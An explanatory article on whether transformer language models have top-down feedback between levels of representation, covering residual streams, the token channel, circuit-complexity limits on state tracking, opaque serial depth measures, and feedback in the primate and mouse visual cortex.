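# Whether transformer language models have feedback between levels of representation

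## What feedback between levels means and how a transformer computes

Feedback between levels of representation occurs when a more abstract description of an input influences a less abstract one. In reading, the strokes on a page give evidence about letters, and the letters give evidence about words. With feedback, knowing the word can also change which letters the reader sees. A transformer, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, passes information through its layers in one direction only. Whether it has anything like feedback depends on how it computes and on which of several meanings of "feedback" is used.

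Suppose the last letter of a printed word is smudged, so that a reader sees WOR followed by a shape that could be a K or an R. The reader takes it for a K because WORK is a word and WORR is not. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) simulated this case on a computer in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*. Their model has detectors for the line segments that make up letters, for letters, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Segments excite the letters that contain them, letters excite the words that contain them, and active words send activation back down to their letters. For the last letter of WORK, the simulation received only segments that K and R share. At first, the activations of the K and R detectors rose together. By about the fourth update cycle, the detector for WORK had become active enough to push K ahead of R. K's activation then rose towards 0.8,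 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while R settled well below it because only the segments supported it.

Bottom-up processing runs from the input towards more abstract descriptions, and top-down processing runs in the opposite direction. McClelland and Rumelhart call these "data driven" and "conceptually driven" processing. In *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) do not count a loop as top-down when a layer feeds its own earlier state back into itself, because no higher level acts on a lower one.

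In the 1981 simulation, words change the representation of letters through connections that run from words to letters. In a transformer, this kind of connection and this kind of effect don't have to occur together.

### From text to the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. A common word like "work" is usually a single token, so the model does not receive its individual letters. The closest equivalent to a word with a smudged letter, such as WOR_, is a misspelt or garbled word that is split into a few odd fragments.

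The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the token at each position in the sequence. Embeddings had 512 numbers in the original transformer of 2017 and 12,288 in GPT-3. The embedding and information about the token's position enter a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 layers as the usual range, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately.

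Attention works by matching. From the current state at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

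Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns scores into weights. A layer runs many such attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It gives every later position a weight of zero, because the model is trained to predict the next token at each position and could otherwise copy it from the input. In Jurafsky and Martin's sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention at "it" can draw on "chicken" and "road" but not on "tired", the later word that settles which of them is meant. The state at "it" does not change when the model reaches "tired", so the model can resolve the pronoun only at "tired" or later.

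What a layer computes, it adds to the state it received. Writing $h_i^{\ell}$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell+1}$ for everything that the next layer computes,

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} + F_{\ell+1}\!\left(h_1^{\ell}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the components that have written to it so far (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Later layers can therefore add to, refine or cancel what earlier layers wrote, but they cannot make an earlier layer compute again using the corrected result. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) states that "later interpretations cannot directly revise earlier states".

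After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. One such run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to its input and runs again. The causal mask prevents earlier positions from attending to the new token, so their keys and values stay the same, and the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Each layer reads only its own cached keys and values, so when layer 5 processes the new token, it uses what layer 5 computed for the earlier tokens, not what layer 20 computed.

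During training, backpropagation carries the prediction error backwards from the output towards the first layer to adjust the network's weights. It does not run while a trained model processes a sentence, so it is not feedback in the sense of the WORK example, where the word changes how a reader interprets the letters they are looking at. Mittal and colleagues make the same distinction for an older network, the Helmholtz machine, whose top-down path influences how the bottom-up path learns but not what it computes at the moment.

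### Layers are not levels

A transformer partly resembles a taller version of the 1981 model, with letters near the bottom, words above them and meaning at the top. Early layers handle token identity, position and syntax, middle layers build meaning from context, and late layers compress the result towards a prediction, according to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026). *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that, across twelve models, word fragments merge into whole words in the first 6–30% of the layers.

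If anything, abstractness rises with depth and then falls near the output. A model learns to predict the next token, so the stream near the output mostly represents that token, which is about as concrete as anything in the network. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) lists four phases proposed in earlier work, the last two of which are gathering candidate next tokens and then suppressing features that have become irrelevant to the choice. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) hypothesizes four stages but describes their boundaries as fuzzy, with more than one stage possibly under way at once.

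A single state can also hold several levels at once, because different kinds of information can occupy different subspaces of a vector with thousands of entries. Both Jurafsky and Martin and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describe this arrangement. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied 25 models using probes, which are small classifiers that learn to read a property from a model's internal state. One probe was trained to identify the dictionary word (*walk* for *walked*), and the other the grammatical form (past tense). In English, a simple linear probe recovered the grammatical form with 90–100% accuracy at nearly every depth. Accuracy for the dictionary word began at 80–100% and fell in later layers. The grammar result is more reliable, because when Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label as a control, their probes learned those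 labels about as well as the real dictionary words. The high early accuracy for dictionary words is therefore little evidence of how the model organises its vocabulary.

Spelling is the closest case to the WORK example, and it appears in surprisingly late layers. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell out tokens letter by letter. One of them, LLaMA3-8B, spelled 94% of its tokens entirely correctly. Yet the embeddings did not contain the full spelling. In three of the models, a probe could read the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but it did progressively worse on later letters. In the layers above, probe accuracy rose, dipped and then jumped. In LLaMA3-8B, the jump came about 45% of the way through the layers. Part of this late rise probably occurred because Hiraoka and Inui probed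 the state just before the model wrote each letter, so in the upper layers the probes were reading the letter it was about to write.

The timing was different when probes had to count the characters of a whole string from the state at its last token. *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports that in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this information rose sharply within the first two or three layers. It was preserved best for normal words, less well for misspelt ones, and worst for random letters. Although this pattern closely resembles the help that WORK gives to its K, the model could simply have learned the spellings of normal words better because they are far more common in training text. That would not require a word-level representation to act on a letter-level one.

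While a human reader goes from letters to the word, a language model often starts with a token that stands for the word and then has to produce the letters from what it learned in training. A later layer may therefore hold the lower-level description. Whether high levels influence low levels is thus a separate question from whether there is a path from deep layers to shallow ones.

### Four meanings of "feedback"

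The most literal meaning is *a deep-to-shallow path within one token's computation*. For example, layer 20 would recognise WORK and send the result to layer 5 at the same position, which would then read the smudge again. As *Turbo Connection* (2026) points out, this is circular, because layer 5 needs the output of layer 20, which in turn needs the output of layer 5. The only way around this is to run the layers more than once per token, as looped transformers do, which takes more computation. The 1981 simulation did the equivalent by updating all its detectors once per cycle from their values in the previous cycle. A standard transformer runs each layer once per token, so it has no such path.

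The circularity disappears if the deep state goes to later positions, because the earlier token's computation is already complete. Layer 20 at the smudge would pass its output to layer 5 at the next token. This could not repair the state at the smudge, but computation at later positions could start from WORK. Ordinary attention does not provide this path either. It connects positions within the same layer, so shallow layers "have no access to the preceding position's deeper hidden representations" (*Attention Latent Feedback*, 2026).

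A standard transformer does have *return through the written token*, or the token channel. If the model writes "WORK", that token enters the first layer on the next forward pass, which makes the deepest layer's conclusion available to the shallowest. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, call this the only downward route in the architecture, and a very narrow one. A choice from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ carries at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits, about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens, whereas the state it comes from has thousands of numbers. The token doesn't include the probabilities behind the choice. A model that gave K a probability of 60% and R one of 40% passes on only K, although it may be able to work out the odds again from the text. The channel is also open only while the model generates, because when it reads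 a prompt, the next token comes from the user's text, whatever the model had predicted.

*Functional top-down influence* does not require backward connections. For example, layer 4 might represent the last letter as "K or R", layer 10 might combine the fragments into WORK, and a head in layer 15 might use the word to write "K" into the stream. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the state at layer 4 remains ambiguous, but from layer 15 on the model has a letter-level representation changed by a word-level one. Mittal and colleagues note that the transformer has no built-in tendency towards a bottom-up pass followed by a top-down one, which leaves open whether training produces such a tendency.

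Whether this last case is feedback or just a longer one-way computation depends on the definition. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* defines top-down feedback as projections from higher-order layers to lower-order ones, which rules this case out. A psychologist of reading might accept a looser definition. McClelland and Rumelhart assumed that people's answers in letter-recognition experiments depend only on the letter level at the moment of read-out. By that standard, the case would count because the word leads the letter level to end up holding a K. Not every letter that appears in late layers would count, though. When a model spells out an intact token, it retrieves letters from a word, but there is no ambiguous letter evidence for the word to override.

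Each meaning calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Meaning of "feedback" | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| Deep-to-shallow path within one token | The architecture or code, which shows whether layers run again |
| Deep-to-shallow path to later positions | The architecture for whether the path exists; models trained with and without it for whether it helps |
| Return through the written token | Experiments that remove or alter what the model writes and measure the effect on later answers |
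| Functional top-down influence | Probes to find the two levels; interventions on internal states to test whether one changes the other |

Functional influence is the hardest to establish. If one probe finds "WORK" at layer 10 and another finds "K" at layer 15, this shows only the order of events, since both could derive separately from the same early evidence. The usual remedy is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an internal state with one from another run, say one in which the model read WORD, and checks whether the letter found at the later layer changes from K to D. But because a single stream holds several levels, the transplanted state may contain the letter D as well as the word. To show that the word caused the change, the experimenter has to replace only the part of the state that represents the word and leave the part that represents the letters unchanged.

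## Which parts of a transformer can influence which

In the equation for the residual stream, each of a transformer's internal states depends directly only on states one layer below it, at the same position or earlier ones. Those states depend in the same way on the layer below them, and so on down to the embeddings. So the state at position $j$ and layer $m$ can influence the state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ only if $j \le i$ and $m < \ell$.

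This rule holds for any weights, so training can't create a link that the rule excludes. A model may still leave some of the allowed links unused, since an attention head can give a position almost no attention weight.

### A grid of three tokens and three layers

Suppose that a model with three layers reads the words "thanks for all". Call the three positions A, B and C, so that B2 is the state at "for" after layer 2. The embeddings lie below layer 1. Within one forward pass, the nine states have these links:

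| State | Can influence | Cannot influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | A2, B2, C2, A3, B3, C3 | B1, C1 |
| B1 | B2, C2, B3, C3 | A1, C1, A2, A3 |
| C1 | C2, C3 | A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3 |
| A2 | A3, B3, C3 | A1, B1, C1, B2, C2 |
| B2 | B3, C3 | A1, B1, C1, A2, C2, A3 |
| C2 | C3 | A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, A3, B3 |
| A3, B3, C3 | none of the nine | all the others |

Of the 72 conceivable links from one state to another, 18 exist, and every one of them leads upwards.

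A3 cannot reach A1, so a standard transformer has no feedback in the most literal sense, which is a path from deeper to shallower layers within one token's computation. A3 cannot reach B1 either, so the first layer at "for" cannot use the deepest representation of "thanks". When a model reads a prompt, it usually computes layer 1 for all the tokens, then layer 2 for all of them, so B1 is finished before A3 exists. When a model generates text, it completes column A before it starts on B. A3 is then available when layer 1 computes B1, and the only obstacle is that the designers did not make it an input.

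The grid does not rule out functional top-down influence, because the rule orders states by layer, regardless of what they represent. The link from B2 to B3 could carry a word's influence on one of its letters, but only experiments on trained models can show whether it does.

### Two features that look like feedback

A model consults the key-value cache again and again while it writes, which is easy to mistake for a loop. But layer 3 computes its key and value for "thanks" from A2, and it uses them only to produce A3, B3, C3 and the layer-3 states of later tokens. The cache thus carries information from A2 forward to later positions and up by one layer, never down. A model that threw the cache away and recomputed everything from the text would get the same results, apart from rounding. (Some looped transformers share a cache between passes through the same layers, which changes the picture.)

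Bidirectional encoders let each position draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) covers causal models and encoders with one formula, in which attention at position $i$ sums over positions 1 to $c$. A causal model has $c = i$, and an encoder has $c = n$, the length of the text. In an encoder's grid, C1 can influence A2, and the number of links rises from 18 to 27. When BERT processes "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the state at "it" can draw on "tired" from the first layer on.

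All 27 links still lead upwards. If a late layer of BERT resolves "it" to the chicken, the early states at "it" do not change. BERT therefore uses context from both sides without feedback between levels. In its ordinary use, it also lacks the token channel, because it does not feed its output back in.

### The token channel

In a model that generates text, the token channel adds a link from the top of each column to the bottom of the next. For a model with $L$ layers, Tirosh and colleagues write it as

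$$h_i^{L} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

where $p_i$ contains the probabilities for the next token and $x_{i+1}$ is the token that the model picks. If the model itself wrote "for" after "thanks", A3 can influence B1 by way of that word. Even A1 can now influence B1, by going up to A3 and returning through the text. With both later words written by the model, every state can reach every state at a later position, which brings the number of links to 36. Nothing changes within a column, where A3 still cannot reach A1.

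The limit of about 17 bits per token applies to a vocabulary of 100,000. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, exactly $2^{18}$, so each token carries at most 18 bits. The state from which the model chooses the token consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. Writing out one state bit for bit would take 1,024 tokens.

That comparison probably overstates the loss, since much of what those bits could encode may be noise or useless later. But a token carries its full 18 bits only if the model considers all tokens equally likely, which is rare. A choice between K at 60% and R at 40% carries 0.97 bits, and a nearly certain choice carries almost none.

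### How chain of thought lengthens a computation

Attention lets a layer read any earlier position directly, so information can reach a later position without extra steps. The model's serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in one forward pass, therefore equals the number of layers. A longer prompt adds computation that the model can do in parallel, but it doesn't increase the serial depth.

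Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, gets around the limit by using the token channel. Each written token starts another forward pass, which can build on the result of the previous one. A 26-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore have a chain of 2,600 layers. But the chain passes through the text at every token, so chain of thought works best for problems whose partial results fit into a few tokens.

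### The S5 task

One such problem is to keep track of five cups while someone shuffles them. Each input token stands for one shuffle, and the model has to give the order of the cups at the end. Five cups have 120 possible orders. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 ways of reordering five things $S_5$, and the state after shuffle $a_i$ is

$$s_i = a_i \circ s_{i-1}$$

where $\circ$ means applying one reordering after another. The sequence matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. A model cannot solve the task by counting how often each shuffle occurs, as it could if it only had to say whether someone had flipped a light switch an even number of times.

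The obvious method takes one step per shuffle. A faster method combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, but the number of layers in a transformer is fixed.

Whether a fixed number of layers could be enough after all depends on two classes of problems, each defined by the circuits that can solve the problems in it. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output.

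- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input. A gate can take any number of inputs and check, for example, whether more than half of them are on.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. The gates take only two inputs each, and their number again grows polynomially.

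Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. A transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0, because attention consists mostly of large sums and TC0 circuits can add many numbers at once. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that the $S_5$ task is NC1-complete, which means that any other problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a shuffling problem. If such a transformer could solve the $S_5$ task at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

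Almost nobody expects TC0 and NC1 to be equal, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) still described the difference between them as unproven in January. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) noted that proving strong lower bounds against general TC0 circuits was an open problem. The question may be settled soon. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) described a run of lower bounds proved by AI, including one for matrix multiplication that he had not expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP. He does not list a result on TC0 versus NC1.

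A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes its state to the next step. It can solve the $S_5$ task with a fixed number of layers because its serial depth grows with the text. Common state-space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer, also update a running state, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that they remain within TC0. Their updates are simple enough for a parallel computation to give the same result.

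### How much depth is enough

The impossibility result concerns sequences of unlimited length. For sequences up to a given length, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that modest depth is enough. Their theorem covers all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check, and $S_5$ is a hard case of these. For inputs of up to $n$ tokens, a transformer needs no more than

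$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. By this formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 77 layers for 262,144. The 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B would be enough for about a billion. A looped transformer can do the same with about twice the depth.

A transformer whose depth grows logarithmically can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network, since each round can double the length of the paths already found. This problem, too, is probably outside TC0. Other problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, are probably still too hard for transformers of this depth.

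These theorems show that suitable weights exist, for an idealised transformer whose attention falls entirely on the best-matching positions. They do not show that training finds the weights. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences from a slightly smaller version of the task, with the 60 even permutations of five objects. For each model they recorded the last position at which it was still at least 95% accurate, and they kept the best of several training runs. The depth $d$ that a model needed for length $n$ closely followed

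$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

Each doubling of the length required about five more layers, close to the four in the theorem. By this fit, a model with 6 layers can handle about 23 shuffles and one with 24 layers about 310. Extra width helped much less. Among models with 6 layers, widening the state from 128 to 1,024 numbers raised the fitted length only from about 9 shuffles to about 30. The width result rests on four sizes, but it agrees with another theorem in the paper, by which a transformer of fixed depth could solve problems outside TC0 only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in the length of the input.

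A trained transformer can also do less than its layers allow. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on $S_5$. The models solved sequences of up to 6 shuffles but could only guess at 12, even with eight times the training. Models of the same depth with a feedback channel solved longer sequences.

Chain of thought has its own threshold. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes only about $\log n$ tokens of reasoning remains within TC0. The reason lies in the small capacity of the token channel. If the model writes $c \log_2 n$ tokens, the number of different texts it could write is

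$$|\mathcal{V}|^{\,c \log_2 n} = n^{\,c \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

which is only polynomial in $n$. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore test all of these texts at the same time. For each one, it checks whether the model would really have written every token, given the tokens before it, and then it takes the answer from the text that passes. A short chain of thought thus saves the circuit no serial work that it could not replace with more gates.

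This shortcut fails when the model writes one token per shuffle, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the number of shuffles. But the task itself becomes easy, because at each step the model only has to read the last order it wrote and the next shuffle, then look up the result in a table of 120 × 120 entries. A fixed number of layers can do this because the table stays the same size however long the sequence is. Specifying one of 120 orders takes less than 7 bits, which fits easily in a single token.

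### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a rough measure of serial depth, since a single layer performs many operations in succession and different designs count layers differently. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, replace it with circuit depth. The depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

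Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ with a number of gates polynomial in the network's parameter count, and $P$ ranges over the paths through each circuit. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table could make almost any function shallow. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Adding $k$ numbers takes a depth of $\log_2 k$, rounded up, because pairs can be added at the same time.

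Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies its activation function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3, so the total depth is 9.

*Opaque* serial depth is the greatest depth between two points where a person could read the intermediate result. In an ordinary language model those points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass. If a model fed the state of a deep layer back to its first layer without going through text, each such step would add another pass to the total.

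Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a variant called NLS depth. It allows any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and at most $10^{26}$ gates. An output counts as readable only if the model learned to produce it as ordinary text or similar human material in its initial training. This excludes newly invented symbols and tokens through which the developers ran backpropagation.

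Both groups calculated the figure for Gemma 3 1B by hand, at its maximum context of 32,768 tokens. In 22 of the model's 26 layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens.

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Redwood Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 19 | 0 |
| 22 layers that read 512 tokens | 22 × 169 = 3,718 | 22 × 73 = 1,606 |
| 4 layers that read the whole context | 4 × 181 = 724 | 4 × 79 = 316 |
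| Final normalisation and output | 29 | 32 |
| Total | 4,490 | 1,954 |

The second total is less than half the first for the same model. Redwood's calculation uses more powerful gates, which can merge several small operations into one, and it runs the normalisation steps in parallel with other work. Depth figures are therefore useful only for comparing models under the same rules. Both totals are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a network is generally intractable.

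Under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doubling the context length adds only 8 to the upper bound of 4,490 on opaque serial depth. Written reasoning has a far larger effect on total serial depth. With 1,000 tokens of it, the longest chain could reach about 4.5 million operations, while the opaque serial depth stays at no more than 4,490.

A high NLS depth can come from trivial computation. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from China, each of the 61 layers runs two repeated normalisation procedures, and each procedure adds 100 to the NLS depth. Across all layers this adds 12,200, even though each procedure handles only 16 numbers from earlier layers and has no learned parameters. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in its definition of NLS depth.

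## Feedback in the brain and in human perception

Most upward links in a monkey's visual cortex have a partner that leads back down, whereas all 18 links in the grid of three tokens and three layers lead upwards. In *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, Felleman and Van Essen (1991) compiled studies in which anatomists had injected a tracer into one area of a macaque's brain and looked for it in others. They counted 305 pathways among 32 areas that contribute to vision, 31% of the 992 that would exist if every area projected to every other. Of these, 242 form two-way pairs and five appear to run one way only. Nobody had clearly tested the reverse direction for the other 58. The downward pathway in a pair can be the stronger one. For example, V4, an intermediate area, projects reliably to V1, where most visual signals enter the cortex, while the direct pathway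 from V1 to V4 is weak and occasional.

Ascending and descending pathways in the cortex are distinguished by where they begin and end among its six layers of cells, which are unrelated to the layers of a transformer. Ascending pathways end mainly in layer 4 and usually begin above it. Descending pathways end outside layer 4 and begin either below it or on both sides of it. Felleman and Van Essen used these rules to arrange the visual areas in ten levels. About 10% of the pathways and relationships did not fit cleanly, though they suspected that most of these exceptions came from imprecise data. In *Anatomy of hierarchy*, Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) quantified the criterion as the percentage of a pathway's source neurons that lie above layer 4. The higher the percentage, the further the pathway ascends. They also found that feedback pathways outnumber feedforward ones and span longer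 distances.

Neuroscientists disagree about what the brain's feedback connections do. *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex* (2021) contrasts two views. In the traditional view, the brain recognises objects largely without feedback and uses feedback only to select what to attend to. In the other view, most of the cortex's computation happens in loops between areas.

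### The forward sweep and what follows it

In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) use the time neurons take to respond to a picture to distinguish two phases of visual processing. Activity first sweeps rapidly upwards through many visual areas. Connections within areas and feedback from higher areas then begin to change what the neurons respond to, although the picture stays the same. Lamme and Roelfsema suspect that the first sweep alone cannot produce conscious vision.

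The term "recurrent" covers both lateral connections, which return an area's output to the same area, and feedback connections, which carry it to a lower one (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020). Recurrent processing also overlaps in time with the feedforward sweep. According to Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, feedback can affect the next lower area within 10 milliseconds, so it may arrive while feedforward signals are still travelling to higher areas.

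Late activity in V1 correlates with whether an animal sees a stimulus. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001) reports that when monkeys missed a stimulus that was easy to see, their V1 activity was weaker only in a component that began more than 100 milliseconds after the stimulus. But whatever made the monkeys miss the stimulus could also have weakened the late activity.

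In people, researchers often try to cut the late phase short by showing a picture briefly and following it with a meaningless pattern, called a mask, or with more pictures in quick succession. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes in the ventral visual pathway*, measured the brain's magnetic fields while people watched such a stream. When each picture was shown for less time, the first response peaked earlier, but information about the object's category appeared later. Shorter viewing thus led to more processing afterwards, partly in the early visual cortex. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream in the human brain* (2025) found a similar order with masks, in which recurrence altered the early visual cortex first and an object-selective area later.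 In the object-selective area, it shifted the representation from features of medium complexity to more complex ones.

### Images that a feedforward network misses

Primates can recognise an object within about 200 milliseconds, so a single forward sweep might be enough. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) tried to refute this idea in *Evidence that recurrent circuits*. They reasoned that if primates use recurrence, its effects should show on images that primates recognise easily but a one-way network does not. They used AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, as the one-way network.

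Kar and colleagues showed two monkeys and 88 people 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose which of two objects it contained. The researchers scored performance using $d'$, a measure of sensitivity on which 0 means guessing. The primates beat AlexNet by at least 1.5 on 266 "challenge" images, while the two differed by no more than 0.4 on 149 "control" images.

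Kar and colleagues then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the top of the brain's pathway for object recognition. For each 10-millisecond window, they trained linear classifiers to identify the object from the recorded activity, much as researchers use probes on a language model. The median time at which the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

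Several checks ruled out simple explanations for the 30-millisecond delay. IT neurons started to respond to both groups of images at almost the same time. When Kar and colleagues equalised contrast and similar properties across the images, a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained. The delay was about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the images without a task, and it also appeared in data from untrained monkeys.

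AlexNet's upper layers predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds after the image appeared, but less than 20% later. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses 5.8 percentage points better than shallow ones did, and a small network with recurrent connections also outperformed the shallow ones. Kar and colleagues suggest that the added layers partly substitute for recurrent loops, since unrolling a loop turns it into extra layers.

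In another experiment, a mask replaced the image after a set time. When the image was shown for 67 milliseconds, the monkeys did worse on challenge images than on control images by 0.81 units of $d'$. At 267 milliseconds, the difference was gone. Responses to partly hidden objects are also late and sensitive to masks. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (2026) reports that these responses were delayed by 50 to 100 milliseconds across earlier studies.

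These results show that hard images need additional processing, but not where it happens. At 10 to 15 milliseconds per stage, a 30-millisecond delay leaves time for at least two more stages, which could form a path from IT down to V4 or V1 and back. Kar and colleagues could not exclude loops within IT, input from the frontal lobe or a route through structures below the cortex. A longer one-way route would also cause a delay.

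### Switching off the source

Kar and DiCarlo (2021) tested whether IT depends on input from the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal-lobe region that exchanges connections with IT. They used a drug to suppress neurons there while monkeys identified objects. The object information in IT deteriorated from about 150 milliseconds after an image appeared, and the monkeys made more mistakes on images for which this information normally emerges late. Both the IT activity and the mistakes became more like those of one-way models.

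Wehrheim and Kar (2026), in *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral*, tested whether the prefrontal region merely reads the answer out of IT, using recordings from 437 neurons in IT and 234 in the prefrontal region. If it were a read-out, its activity should match the monkeys' choices better than IT activity does, and it did not. Prefrontal activity accounted for about 10% of the variation in IT responses, and for markedly more on late-solved images. Removing this predictable part from the IT data made the object harder to decode, especially for late-solved images. This last analysis could not by itself establish the direction of influence, because prefrontal activity would also predict IT activity if it were merely a copy of it. The drug experiment provides the causal evidence.

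Work on mice comes closer to the example of the smudged letter in WORK. *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex under top-down modulation* (2024) used displays in which stripes seem to continue across an area that has none. V1 neurons responded to the illusory stripes, though later than to real ones. When the experimenters used light to inhibit two higher visual areas in six mice, the V1 response to the illusory stripes shrank, but the response to real stripes did not. The higher areas therefore changed what V1 represented where the input was missing.

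Such a conclusion requires recordings from the lower area. Worse performance after an experimenter silences a higher area is not enough, because the higher area may do part of the processing itself. *Performance in even a simple perceptual task depends on mouse secondary visual areas* (2021) found that the loss of feedback to V1 could not by itself explain the deficit in its mice.

Late activity also matters only in some circumstances. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex in perception* (2022), the experimenters silenced V1 in mice starting 200 milliseconds after a stimulus changed, which left the initial response intact. This hurt the mice's performance only in sessions when they reacted slowly. Wyatte and colleagues note that the first IT responses already identify clearly visible objects despite changes in position, size and lighting.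 The evidence for feedback is therefore best for objects that are hidden, ambiguous or otherwise hard to recognize, and much everyday recognition may need little feedback.

### Predictive coding

None of these experiments reveals what the downward signals contain. Rao and Ballard (1999), in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex*, proposed that they contain predictions, and that the upward signals contain errors. Their scheme repeats four steps:

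1. A higher area sends down a prediction of the activity in the area below.
2. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its actual activity.
3. It sends the difference, the prediction error, back up.
4. The higher area adjusts its estimate to reduce the error and sends a new prediction.

An area in the middle of the hierarchy has to satisfy both of its neighbours. Let $x$ be the activity it receives from below, $r$ its own estimate of what caused that activity, and $r_{td}$ the prediction of $r$ that arrives from above. Leaving out some refinements, the estimate changes over time as

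$$\frac{dr}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, U^{\top}(x - Ur) + \frac{1}{\sigma_{td}^2}\,(r_{td} - r)$$

The matrix $U$ contains learned features and converts the estimate $r$ into a prediction $Ur$ of the input $x$, so $x - Ur$ is the error from below. $\sigma^2$ stands for the unreliability of the input, and $\sigma_{td}^2$ for the unreliability of the prediction from above.

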